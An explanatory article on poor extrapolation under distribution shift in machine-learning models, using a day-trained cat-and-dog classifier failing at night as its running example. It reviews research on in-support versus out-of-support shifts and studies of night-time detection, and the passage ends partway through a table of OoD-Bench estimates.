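# Poor extrapolation in trained models: why a model trained on daytime photos fails at night

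## What does it mean for a model to extrapolate poorly?

A machine-learning model extrapolates poorly when it fails to apply what it learned to kinds of input that its training examples didn't include. This is one way models fail once they are in use, and it can happen even when a person would see at once that the task is still the same. For instance, a tumour detector trained on one hospital's tissue slides may do badly on slides from another hospital.

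A simpler case is a program that tells cats from dogs. A team labels several thousand daytime photos and uses them to train a classifier, which is a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of categories. The classifier does well on new daytime photos but starts making mistakes when someone connects it to a garden camera and leaves it running overnight. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) uses the same animals and the same change from day to night to introduce terms for this kind of failure.

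In that vocabulary, the reference distribution is the source of the data that developers use to build a model for its task. For the cat-or-dog classifier, this is daytime photos of pets, with whatever mix of breeds and backgrounds the team happened to collect. The shifted distribution is the different source of data that the model receives in use or in a test. The change from one to the other is a distribution shift.

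The team can train a model from scratch, starting from random settings and using only its own labelled photos of cats and dogs. Or it can fine-tune a model, which means continuing to train it on those photos after pre-training, a first round of training on a large general dataset such as ImageNet (a big collection of labelled photographs). For a fine-tuned model, the reference distribution is the fine-tuning data alone. If the team's own photos include no night scenes, night is new relative to the reference distribution, even if the pre-training data included thousands of them.

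### In-support and out-of-support shifts

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every input the shifted distribution can produce "could also be reasonably sampled from the reference distribution", and out-of-support if at least one could not.

Their example of an out-of-support shift is the change from day to night. In their example of an in-support shift, 90% of the cats in the reference photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and then the proportions reverse. A model may well have learned to treat a lawn as evidence of a dog, in which case it will now misclassify many outdoor cats. The shift is still in-support because the reference data already contained some cats on lawns, though few.

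Whether an input is in-support depends on how its features are combined, as well as on the features themselves. If *all* the reference cats had been indoors, the same reversal would be out-of-support, because the reference distribution could not reasonably produce a cat on a lawn, even with plenty of cats and plenty of lawns in the training data.

People in the field often call any such change "out-of-distribution", including both the reversed proportions and the night photos. The narrower terms are useful because an in-support shift rules out poor extrapolation as the cause of a failure, since there is nothing to extrapolate to. Under an out-of-support shift, a model can extrapolate poorly, but it need not. A classifier that relied on the outline of the ears might still do well at night. Comparing the two sources of data is enough to tell whether the inputs are new, but whether extrapolation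 is poor depends on what a particular model does with them.

### Why the definition says "reasonably"

The definition needs the word "reasonably" to be usable. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues define the support strictly, as the set of inputs where the probability density is non-zero. Density measures how concentrated probability is around a given input. This strict definition has two problems when applied to photographs.

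A finite sample can show that some kind of photo is rare, but not that it is impossible. If the team looks through 10,000 reference photos and finds no night scene, the source might still produce one occasionally. Even if the true rate were three in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain no night scenes about 5% of the time.

The other problem is that almost any image has some tiny probability. Camera sensors add a small random error to each pixel. The usual mathematical model of that error is a bell curve, which gives very large errors a minuscule but nonzero probability. A daytime camera could therefore, in principle, produce a perfect picture of a dog at midnight through noise alone. Strictly speaking, the support of the daytime distribution is then the set of all possible images, so every shift is in-support and the distinction is empty.

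"Reasonably" therefore stands for a probability threshold, below which an input counts as outside. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would ideally set the threshold on each image's reference density, but that density is very hard to estimate for images, so they train a classifier to estimate a ratio of densities instead. No theory determines where to set the threshold. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a rule of this type, which counts an input as shared by two distributions only if its probability under each is at least some fraction ε of its probability under the other. They object that the choice of ε is arbitrary and prefer a gradual weighting proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are the input's densities under the two distributions. The weight shrinks as the input becomes rare in either.

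Support is better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no property, because a reference set with one night photo in ten thousand is almost the same, for training purposes, as one with none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accordingly describe some in-support shifts as "close" to out-of-support ones. The two categories are still convenient, as long as the boundary between them is understood to be a choice.

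### The convex hull as a rival definition

A rival definition uses geometry and seems to avoid the judgement call. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and the training set as a cloud of such points. The convex hull of the cloud is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts this definition in an appendix, with a footnote expressing surprise that the machine-learning literature did not already contain one.

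The problem with it, as the same appendix points out, is that in high dimensions, even new points from the *same* distribution tend to land outside the hull. A small calculation shows how quickly this happens.

Take 1,000 training points with 3,000 coordinates each, and let the coordinates be independent of one another. Now draw one more point from the same distribution and look at a single coordinate. The new value and the 1,000 old ones are 1,001 draws from one source, so the new value has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the largest and a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the smallest. It falls inside the training range with probability 999/1001, or about 99.8%. To fall inside the range on all 3,000 coordinates at once, it has to pass that test 3,000 times:

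(999/1001)^3000 ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.25%.

So roughly 399 of every 400 ordinary new points fall outside the training range in at least one dimension. The hull fits inside the box formed by those ranges and is far smaller. With 1,000 points in 3,000 dimensions, the hull is completely flat, just as two points in a room span only a line, and a new point from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than data points.

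More training data makes a new point more likely to fall inside the box, but has very little effect for the hull. With 50,000 training points, the chance of staying within every range rises to about 89%. For the hull, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely lands inside the hull if the sample is larger than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost surely outside if it is smaller. For 3,000 dimensions, that threshold has 449 digits.

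Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to match, but test images still mostly fall outside the hull of the training images once enough of each image is counted. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on three standard image collections. They kept only a small part of each image, up to 147 numbers (less than 1% of a full ImageNet picture), and found that the share of test images inside the hull dropped exponentially as they kept more numbers. They then repeated the test on an embedding, the list of 512 numbers that a pre-trained network computes from an image before assigning it a category. With ten of those numbers, picked at random, about 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull. With twenty it was 26%, and with thirty, 1%. They conclude that working image models extrapolate practically all the time, and that extrapolation in this sense is not a sign of trouble.

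The published responses disagree. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classification requires extrapolation, even in a feature space of only 64 dimensions, but calls its extent "significant yet limited". This shifts the question from whether a point lies outside the training data to how far outside it lies.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, rejects this conclusion. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, and examined the 128 numbers in the last layer before the decision. He compressed them with an autoencoder, a second network that passes data through a narrow bottleneck and then rebuilds it. Four to eight numbers were enough to rebuild the layer's activity with almost no loss of classification accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all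 the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. He argues that the networks therefore interpolate by the definition that Balestriero and colleagues use.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and ran them through eight common techniques for reducing dimensions. In the resulting pictures, the corners appeared to sit among one another. Bonnasse-Gahot has a partial defence, because the unchanged accuracy shows that his compression kept what the classifier needs, but it does not show that the compression kept the hull. Bending a space can move points into or out of a hull, so whether a photo is "inside" depends on which list of numbers describes it. Each side is right about the list it uses.

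The two sides agree about accuracy, so their dispute matters less than it first seems. When Bonnasse-Gahot widened the bottleneck to 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. Distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification well, and hull membership added little reliable information. The non-convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 departed from this pattern on some measures of distance, but they were also poor classifiers. Balestriero and colleagues end their paper by hoping for better geometric definitions. In both sets of experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the results don't directly show how a model trained on daytime photos will do at night.

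A new daytime photo from the garden camera lies outside the hull of the training photos, and so does a night photo. So checking whether a photo lies outside the hull doesn't distinguish day from night, which is the difference that matters here.

The geometric definition can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose one of the training images is an all-black frame, taken accidentally with the lens cap on. The hull contains every weighted average of training images, and averaging a sunny photo with a black frame gives a dimmer version of the same photo. The hull therefore includes every training photo dimmed to near-darkness, so by this definition the model isn't extrapolating on any of them, even though the black frame taught it nothing about recognizing cats in the dark.

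### Judging novelty by meaningful factors

The night photos differ from the daytime ones in lighting, and support has to be judged in terms of factors like this. Researchers can sometimes judge it exactly. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, built a dataset of more than seven million images in which they controlled the object's pose, position and size, the background, and the colour of the light. With data like these, researchers can list the conditions in the training and test images and compare them.

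Ordinary photographs come with no such list. For images, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests using a short embedding or extracted concepts that people can interpret. In *Tailored Overlap for Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Bruns-Smith, D'Amour and colleagues argue for measuring overlap only with respect to a particular class of functions. Standard measures of the difference between two distributions become infinite when the supports do not overlap, so they can't show how bad the situation is. For the classifier that relies on ear outlines, the tailored approach would mean that day and night overlap in everything the model uses.

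Deciding whether a photo is new to the model still takes judgement, because the answer depends on how finely we describe photos. With enough detail, every future photo is new, since even tomorrow's will carry a date that no training photo has. But if we describe photos only as pictures of pets, a night photo is not new. Lighting is a sensible level of description for this task because it changes the pixels the model must use to work out the answer without changing the answer itself.

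### Three causes of a drop in accuracy

The garden camera's owner can observe this only indirectly, by measuring the gap between reference accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on test data from the reference distribution, and shifted accuracy, the same share on data from the shifted distribution. The gap can arise because the new examples are novel, because they are harder, or because of dataset bias, which is a regularity in the reference data that harms the model once it no longer holds. The indoor cats are an example of dataset bias. Their setting is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the reference distribution but not in the shifted one.

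That last cause is easy to overlook. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new ImageNet test set that researchers built in a careful attempt to reproduce the original. They didn't deliberately add any new kind of picture, yet accuracy fell by 11% to 14% across a broad range of models. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. If the drop had come from years of tuning models to the old test images, the later models should have suffered most, but they dropped less.

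Cai and colleagues offer a way to divide up a drop. Let *P* stand for the reference inputs, *Q* for the shifted inputs and *S* for a set of inputs common to both. Write E(*S*, old) for the model's average error on the common inputs when labels relate to inputs as they did in the reference data, and E(*S*, new) for its error when they relate as in the shifted data. Then

E(*Q*, new) − E(*P*, old) = [E(*S*, old) − E(*P*, old)] + [E(*S*, new) − E(*S*, old)] + [E(*Q*, new) − E(*S*, new)].

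The intermediate terms cancel, so the three brackets add up to the whole drop. The running example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It scores 70% in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% in Maryland. If the first bracket is large, Maryland has more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, and reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If the second is large, people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states, and the model needs new labels or new variables. If the third is large, Maryland has kinds of people who rarely or never appear in the West Virginia data, and somebody should survey them.

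The brackets do not correspond exactly to novelty, bias and difficulty. In the example of the reversed cats and dogs, the bracket where the failure appears depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, a cat on a lawn is labelled a cat both before and after the reversal. Only the frequency of such photos has changed, so the failure appears in the first or third bracket. If the input is only "indoors" or "outdoors", the same failure appears in the second, because "outdoors" used to go with dogs and now goes with cats. The method is also weakest when the new inputs are entirely unfamiliar, because it needs inputs common to both datasets, and daytime photos share almost none with photos taken only at night. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* makes the same assumption of overlap and lists relaxing it as future work.

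A cruder check works even there. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, describes comparisons that keep the test set fixed and train a second model on data from the shifted distribution, or on a mixture of both sources. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the day-trained classifier gets 95% by day and 80% at night, while a second classifier trained on night photos gets 84% at night. Then 11 points of the 15-point drop arise because night photos, with less light and more blur, are harder even for a model trained on them. Only 4 are due to the day-trained model's lack of experience with night photos. The comparison doesn't show whether those 4 points come from darkness itself or from some pattern the model learned from its daytime photos.

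## How much does a day-trained model lose at night?

To find out how much of the night-time loss comes from a model's inexperience with night photos, researchers need three measurements: a day-trained model tested by day, the same model tested at night, and a night-trained model tested at night. Let A(day, night) stand for the accuracy of a model that trained on day photos and took its test on night photos, and name the other two the same way. Then

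A(day, day) − A(day, night) = [A(day, day) − A(night, night)] + [A(night, night) − A(day, night)].

The first bracket is the part of the drop due to harder photos, and the second is the part that training on night photos would recover. The recoverable share is the second bracket divided by the whole drop. With the invented accuracies from earlier, it is 4/15, or about 27%.

This share can overstate poor extrapolation, because adding night photos can also correct a dataset bias. If the night photos come from different cameras or towns than the day photos, the model learns about those too, and it may also do better simply because it has more photos to learn from. The share can also be too low if the night-trained model had too few photos to learn to use all the visible information. These problems recur in the studies below, since none includes the three-way comparison in exactly this form.

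### Traffic signs on Indian roads

Mishra and Lone (2025) report the most dramatic figures in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*. They collected INTSD, 11,016 street images from six Indian districts, nearly all taken at night. Using the eight kinds of sign that INTSD shares with an earlier Indian dataset of daytime photos, they trained each of three recognition systems in three ways: on the day photos alone, on the day photos plus an equal number of night photos, and on night photos alone. They ran every test on night photos.

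The study scores finding a sign separately from naming it, and measures finding with mAP@50 (mean average precision at 50% overlap). A detector draws boxes around suspected signs and gives each a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of the same size just meet this threshold when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. As the detector accepts boxes with lower confidence, it finds more signs but also raises more false alarms. Average precision summarizes that trade-off in one number for each kind of sign, and mAP@50 is the mean over all kinds.

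For naming, the systems received signs already cropped from the image. Precision for one kind of sign is the share of signs given that name that really are of that kind. Macro-precision is the average across all kinds, so a rare sign counts as much as a common one. Accuracy is the share of all signs named correctly. All figures in the table are percentages at night.

| System | Training photos | mAP@50 | Macro-precision | Accuracy |
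|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-TS | Day | 5.31 | 54.01 | 71.81 |
| YOLO-TS | Day and night | 91.82 | 89.38 | 93.92 |
| YOLO-TS | Night | 92.06 | 94.58 | 96.85 |
| LENS-Net | Day | 5.87 | 71.43 | 83.66 |
| LENS-Net | Day and night | 94.32 | 80.44 | 88.98 |
| LENS-Net | Night | 93.82 | 91.89 | 92.95 |
| Earlier Indian classifier | Day | – | 61.03 | 71.63 |
| Earlier Indian classifier | Day and night | – | 87.63 | 92.50 |
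| Earlier Indian classifier | Night | – | 94.87 | 96.41 |

Detection passes 90% with either kind of night training, but macro-precision passes it only for systems trained on night photos alone. With the mixture, macro-precision reaches 80% to 89%, so Mishra and Lone somewhat overstate the result when they write that night photos restore both tasks to above 90%. They also write that this holds when they control for the amount of data, but the control is partial, because adding as many night photos as there were day photos doubles the training set. It's hard to believe that doubling a set of day photos would lift a detector from 5% to 92%, so volume can't be the main explanation there. It could account for more of the smaller gains, such as LENS-Net's rise from 71% to 80% in macro-precision.

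A more serious problem is that the day and night photos come from different datasets. The INTSD team took its photos on its own routes with a cheap action camera and several phones. A detector trained on the older dataset might fail on these images because of the camera, the roads, the size of the signs in the frame, or different rules for which signs get a box. The comparison also has no test on day photos, so A(day, day) is missing and we can't compute a recoverable share.

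Something besides darkness may be lowering the detection scores in the table. The day-trained systems correctly classify 72% to 84% of the signs when the signs are already cropped out, yet their detection scores are close to zero. Darkness severe enough to ruin detection should also make the signs hard to classify. Detectors may do especially badly on dark backgrounds, but a mismatch between the two datasets would produce the same pattern.

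INTSD includes 1,012 day photos from the same routes, taken with the same types of camera, which Mishra and Lone offer to people who want to translate images between day and night. Testing the day-trained detector on these photos would show whether night caused its collapse. Another score of 5% would mean that night had little to do with it. However, the five groups of images used for testing contain only night scenes.

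The night-trained systems' high accuracy, 93% to 97% in the last row for each system, applies only to signs that a person could still read. The team discarded frames in which glare or blur hid every sign, and it put signs that nobody could identify into a separate class, which is not among the eight. These exclusions removed much of what the first bracket should measure before the test began.

### Pedestrians in European cities

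In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) avoid the worst of these problems by taking day and night images from one source, EuroCity Persons (ECP). It contains 47,300 images from vehicles in 31 cities, with people marked by the same rules by day and at night. The researchers rejected another night dataset because it would have introduced differences other than lighting.

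They tested two detectors trained on ECP's day images: Pedestron, which specialises in pedestrians, and a recent version of the general-purpose detector YOLO. They then fine-tuned each on ECP's real night images (4,000 for Pedestron) and tested again. The fine-tuned versions stand in for the night-trained model, although they were trained on both day and night images.

The results below are log-average miss rates, given as percentages, and lower is better. A miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find, which depends on how many false alarms are allowed. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The recoverable shares are calculated from these results. "Reasonable" is the usual term in the field for pedestrians who are fairly large in the image and mostly unobstructed.

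| Detector | Pedestrians | Day | Night, before fine-tuning | Night, after fine-tuning | Recoverable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron | All | 14 | 20 | 14 | 100% |
| Pedestron | Reasonable | 4 | 11 | 7 | 57% |
| Pedestron | Small | 10 | 17 | 11 | 86% |
| Pedestron | Occluded | 24 | 31 | 22 | 129% |
| YOLO | All | 15 | 19 | 16 | 75% |
| YOLO | Reasonable | 4 | 10 | 7 | 50% |
| YOLO | Small | 11 | 17 | 13 | 67% |
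| YOLO | Occluded | 22 | 36 | 28 | 57% |

Across all pedestrians, Pedestron loses 6 points and YOLO loses 4. Fine-tuning recovers all of Pedestron's loss and three-quarters of YOLO's. These losses are far smaller than on the Indian roads, but the miss rate for the easiest pedestrians still rises from 4% to 10% or 11%, and night training removes only about half of that increase. One possible reason is that detectors rarely miss these people in daylight, so a dark coat on an unlit street makes more of a difference.

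These shares are rough. The scores seem to be rounded to whole points, and the gaps are so small that YOLO's 75% could be anything from 50% to 100%. Pedestron's 129% means that, after fine-tuning, it misses fewer half-hidden people at night than the original detector misses by day. Lack of night experience can't explain more than the whole loss, so either the fine-tuning improved the detector in some general way or the half-hidden pedestrians in the night images are easier in some respect. A third detector, given the same amount of extra training on day images, would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

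George and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether artificial night images could replace real ones. They built an image generator that turns a day photo into a night scene but keeps every pedestrian in place, so the boxes drawn for the day photo remain valid. They converted 4,266 day images and fine-tuned the detectors on the results. Without any real night images, this lowered Pedestron's miss rate at night from 20% to 16%, recovering two-thirds of its loss, and YOLO's from 19% to 18%, recovering a quarter. Adding real night images equal in number to 20% of the artificial set (about 850) lowered Pedestron's miss rate to 14%, the same as fine-tuning on the full real set. For YOLO, adding 5% (about 210) lowered it to 17%, and more real images hardly helped.

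This experiment also helps explain the loss. The artificial images show the same streets and people as the day photos they came from, and differ mainly in how the scene looks. They recover two-thirds of Pedestron's loss, which suggests that much of it came from a lack of training images of people in the dark rather than from differences in the streets and crowds at night. The evidence from YOLO is much weaker. Extra images alone don't explain the gain, because two other generators, which the team ran with their default settings, made both detectors worse than they were with no night training. With one of them, Pedestron's miss rate rose to 37%. Their pictures looked more or less like night, but some pedestrians were distorted or missing, so the detectors learned from incorrect examples.

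The method reduces the need for labelling more than the need for night photos. The generator was itself trained on real night images, although the detectors fine-tuned on its output needed few or none.

### Trail cameras and street scenes

The closest match to the garden camera is an experiment by Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They used photos from Caltech Camera Traps, a collection from trail cameras that fire when something warm moves in front of them. They trained one model to detect whether a photo contains an animal using 3,176 day photos, and a second using the same photos plus 3,702 taken at night. A trail camera stays in one spot around the clock, so differences in location are much less likely to explain a gap between day and night results. But most of these cameras switch from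 colour to infrared at night, so their night photos are grey and differ from the day photos in type of image as well as amount of light.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the comparison on BDD100k, a set of driving scenes whose night photos are in colour. One detector trained on 5,000 day images, and the other on those plus 5,000 night images. For each dataset, the researchers also trained a generator to make day photos look like that dataset's night photos, then tested the detectors on the generated images. The detectors had not trained on any generated images.

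| Task and measure | Training photos | Tested on day photos | Tested on day photos made to look like night | Tested on night photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail cameras, F1 | Day | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| Trail cameras, F1 | Day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 |
| Driving, mAP@50 | Day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Driving, mAP@50 | Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |

F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it reports an animal) and recall (the share of the animals it finds). The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. If we take the day-and-night model as the night-trained one, the recoverable share is 58% for the trail cameras and 33% for the driving scenes. Learning about night barely reduced the models' daytime performance.

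It is hard to tell from F1 how badly the day-trained model did on the trail-camera night photos, though the figures look like a near-total collapse. The test set as a whole had equal numbers of photos with and without animals. If its night photos did too, an F1 of 0.073 means the model found between 4% and 8% of the animals. It may have called almost every night photo empty, in which case it was still right about half the time. A program that answered "animal" to every photo would also be right about half the time, but its F1 would be 0.67.

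By the same reasoning, the day-and-night model found between 29% and 57% of the animals at night. People had labelled these photos, so many of the animals it missed were presumably visible. Its misses are therefore a poor measure of how many animals darkness hides, and the true recoverable share is probably above 58%. However, the day-and-night model had more than twice as many photos to learn from, which is a reason to put the share lower.

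The column of altered day photos serves as a control. These pictures show the same places and animals as the day photos, yet the day-trained model's score falls from 0.711 to 0.100, almost as low as on real night photos. So the change in appearance is enough to cause nearly the whole drop, even without different species or behaviour at night. The generator may have blurred or erased some animals, which would lower any model's score. But the second model gets 0.452 on the same pictures, so they must still contain much of the information it needs.

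Hashemi and colleagues also swapped the two generators, so that the trail-camera photos looked like night-time driving scenes instead of infrared images. The day-trained model scored 0.282 and the second model 0.341. The day-trained model did better on these images, which stayed in colour, than on the infrared ones. The gap between the models also shrank to 0.059, perhaps because neither had seen trail-camera photos like these. A model that has learned one kind of night may therefore be little better prepared for another.

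### Vision-language models with unknown training data

Researchers chose the training sets for all the models discussed so far. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, are harder to study this way because the people testing them usually don't control the training data.

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 vision-language models and one ordinary detector could tell if a person was visible in a picture. The computer-generated pictures showed a single human figure at 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres, at three times of day and at midnight. The vision-language models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results don't necessarily hold for the much larger systems of 2026.

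InternVL3-8B's accuracy, averaged over the three distances, fell from 93% by day to 68% at night, GPT-4o-mini's from 90% to 64%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 98% to 79%. Yee and colleagues conclude that all the vision-language models become effectively unusable in low light.

The day and night scores measure slightly different things. Every scene contains a person, so by day the right answer seems always to be yes, and a model that always answered yes would score 100%. At night, the right answer depends on whether a human observer could make out the figure, so it is sometimes no. Gemma-3-4b scores almost 100% by day and 86% at night, the highest night accuracy of any model. But its night macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no", is only 52%, about what one would expect from a model that answers yes nearly every time.

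The night labels also contain errors. People judged 2,000 images, and a statistical model extended their judgements to the rest. In cross-validation, that model agreed with the human judgements 90.5% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 84%. A vision-language model that saw as well as a person would therefore score only about 84% in macro-F1 on such labels. The best model averages 71%, so its shortfall is about 13 points rather than the 29 points that separate it from 100%.

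One part of the experiment helps to separate information hidden by darkness from information that the models failed to use. The researchers passed the dark images through software that imitates a night-vision camera by brightening them, removing noise and raising the contrast. This processing can't add any information about the scene. Yet accuracy rose for 17 of the 18 systems, including GPT-4o-mini, which went from 64% to 76%. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which dropped from 79% to 75%. If the labels for the two sets of images are comparable, the 17 systems that improved had failed to use some of the information in the dark images.

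*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on a more practical task, guiding robots and people with disabilities around obstacles. Of its 1,000 scenes, reconstructed from video, 474 are in daylight, 251 at night, 131 at dusk and 144 in other poor visibility. The best model for guiding a drone, InternVL3.5-8B, reached the goal without a collision on 64% of routes. That figure is an average over all lighting conditions, so the model could do much worse at night. For example, if a quarter of the routes were at night, a model that succeeded on 46% of those and 70% of the rest would also average 64%.

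Even equal scores by day and at night on this task would be weak evidence that a model sees well in the dark. The model receives the target's location and the first two movements along the route, so it can often succeed by continuing towards the target. Hu and colleagues checked whether each model also named the obstacle correctly. Idefics3-8B succeeded while naming the wrong obstacle on 40% of routes and while naming the right one on only 15%. A model that uses the image so little should score about as well when the image is dark. *SynDORBench* has the opposite bias, because its question is only about what the model can see.

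Without knowing how many night photos the models trained on, we can't tell why they scored well or badly at night on either benchmark. A model that fails may have trained on nothing similar, or it may have trained on plenty of night photos and learned little from them. A model that succeeds may have applied what it learned from daytime photos, or it may have trained on so many night street scenes that it didn't need to extrapolate. In the trail-camera experiment, the researchers could tell these cases apart because they chose which photos to leave out of the fine-tuning data.

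## How does this differ from relying on a spurious feature?

The classifier that treats lawns as evidence of dogs fails on photos that contain nothing new. The drop in accuracy can look the same as a drop on night photos, but fixing the two failures requires different data.

### The same task with two sets of photos

Suppose the team has 10,000 reference photos, half of cats and half of dogs, with 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. In the shifted distribution, 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs are indoors.

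| Photo | Reference share | Shifted share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor cat | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/9 |
| Outdoor cat | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Indoor dog | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Outdoor dog | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/9 |

A model that uses only the setting labels every indoor photo "cat" and every outdoor photo "dog". On the reference data, it is right about the indoor cats and outdoor dogs, so it scores 45% + 45% = 90%. After the reversal, those two groups make up only 5% + 5% = 10% of the photos, so it scores 10%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

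The team can correct this with the photos it already has by counting some of them more heavily in training. The weight in the last column is the shifted share divided by the reference share, so for an indoor dog it is 0.45/0.05 = 9. This weight is the reciprocal of the density ratio, which measures how much more likely an input is under the reference distribution than under the shifted one. The 500 indoor dogs now count as 4,500, and the model that uses only the setting scores 10% on the weighted training data, so training no longer favours it.

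The drawback of weights that reproduce the reversal exactly is that the opposite rule, "cats are outdoors", now scores 90%. A team that doesn't know what mix to expect can instead make all four groups equally common, with weights of 0.25/0.05 = 5 and 0.25/0.45 = 5/9, so that any rule based only on the setting scores 50%. Both schemes rely heavily on the 1,000 unusual photos. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², drops from 10,000 photos to about 1,230 with the reversing weights and 3,600 with the balancing ones.

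Now suppose that every reference photo shows a daytime scene, and that cats and dogs appear equally often in each setting. Night photos have a reference probability of zero, so their weight would be a positive number divided by zero, which is undefined. Choosing a very large number instead wouldn't help, because the team has only day photos to weight.

Daylight is present in every training photo, so it gives no information about which animal is shown, and the model can't have learned to treat it as evidence of a dog. The model fails at night because the features it does use, such as coat colour, look different or disappear.

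### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turn this contrast into two measurements. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities under the reference and shifted distributions, *y* the label, and *z* a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the setting or the lighting. Let *S* be the set of such features that occur in only one of the two distributions, and *T* the set of those that occur in both but go with the labels in different proportions. Then

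diversity shift = ½ ∫*S* |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*

correlation shift = ½ ∫*T* √(*p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)) Σ*y* |*p*(*y*|*z*) − *q*(*y*|*z*)| d*z*.

Both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to a feature that is rare in either distribution. The formulas assume that each label is equally common in both distributions.

For the reversed cats and dogs, half the photos are indoors before and after, so the square root is 0.5. An indoor photo's probability of showing a cat falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and its probability of showing a dog rises by the same amount, so the differences add up to 1.6. Outdoor photos give the same figures. The correlation shift is therefore ½(0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8, and the diversity shift is 0. When the photos change from all day to all night, the diversity shift is ½(1 + 1) = 1, and the correlation shift is 0.

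Diversity shift differs slightly from an out-of-support shift because *S* also includes features that disappear. If half the reference photos show night scenes and all the new ones show daytime, the formula gives a diversity shift of 0.25, even though the new photos contain no new features.

Nobody can list all the features of a real photo, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts with a neural network. They train it to predict which of the two datasets a photo came from, given the photo and its label. The network needs the label because some features indicate the source only in combination with it. For example, half the cat-and-dog photos in each dataset are indoors, but a photo of an indoor dog probably comes from the reversed dataset.

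The network represents each photo as eight numbers. The researchers estimate how densely each dataset fills this eight-dimensional space by placing a small bell curve on every photo and adding up the curves. They then draw 10,000 random points. A point where either density is almost zero counts towards diversity shift, and a point where both are above a small threshold counts towards correlation shift.

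The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. When they reversed the link between colour and label, much as in the cats and dogs example, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67. It fell steadily to zero as they made the test data more like the training data. When they coloured the test digits blue, which did not appear in training, the diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift was zero.

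The table gives their estimates for nine of the eleven datasets they measured. The two ImageNet variants are compared with the original ImageNet.

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the trail camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
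| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue slide | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Colours that go with each digit class | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Backgrounds of animals and vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photos, same collection method | 0.01 | 0.49 |

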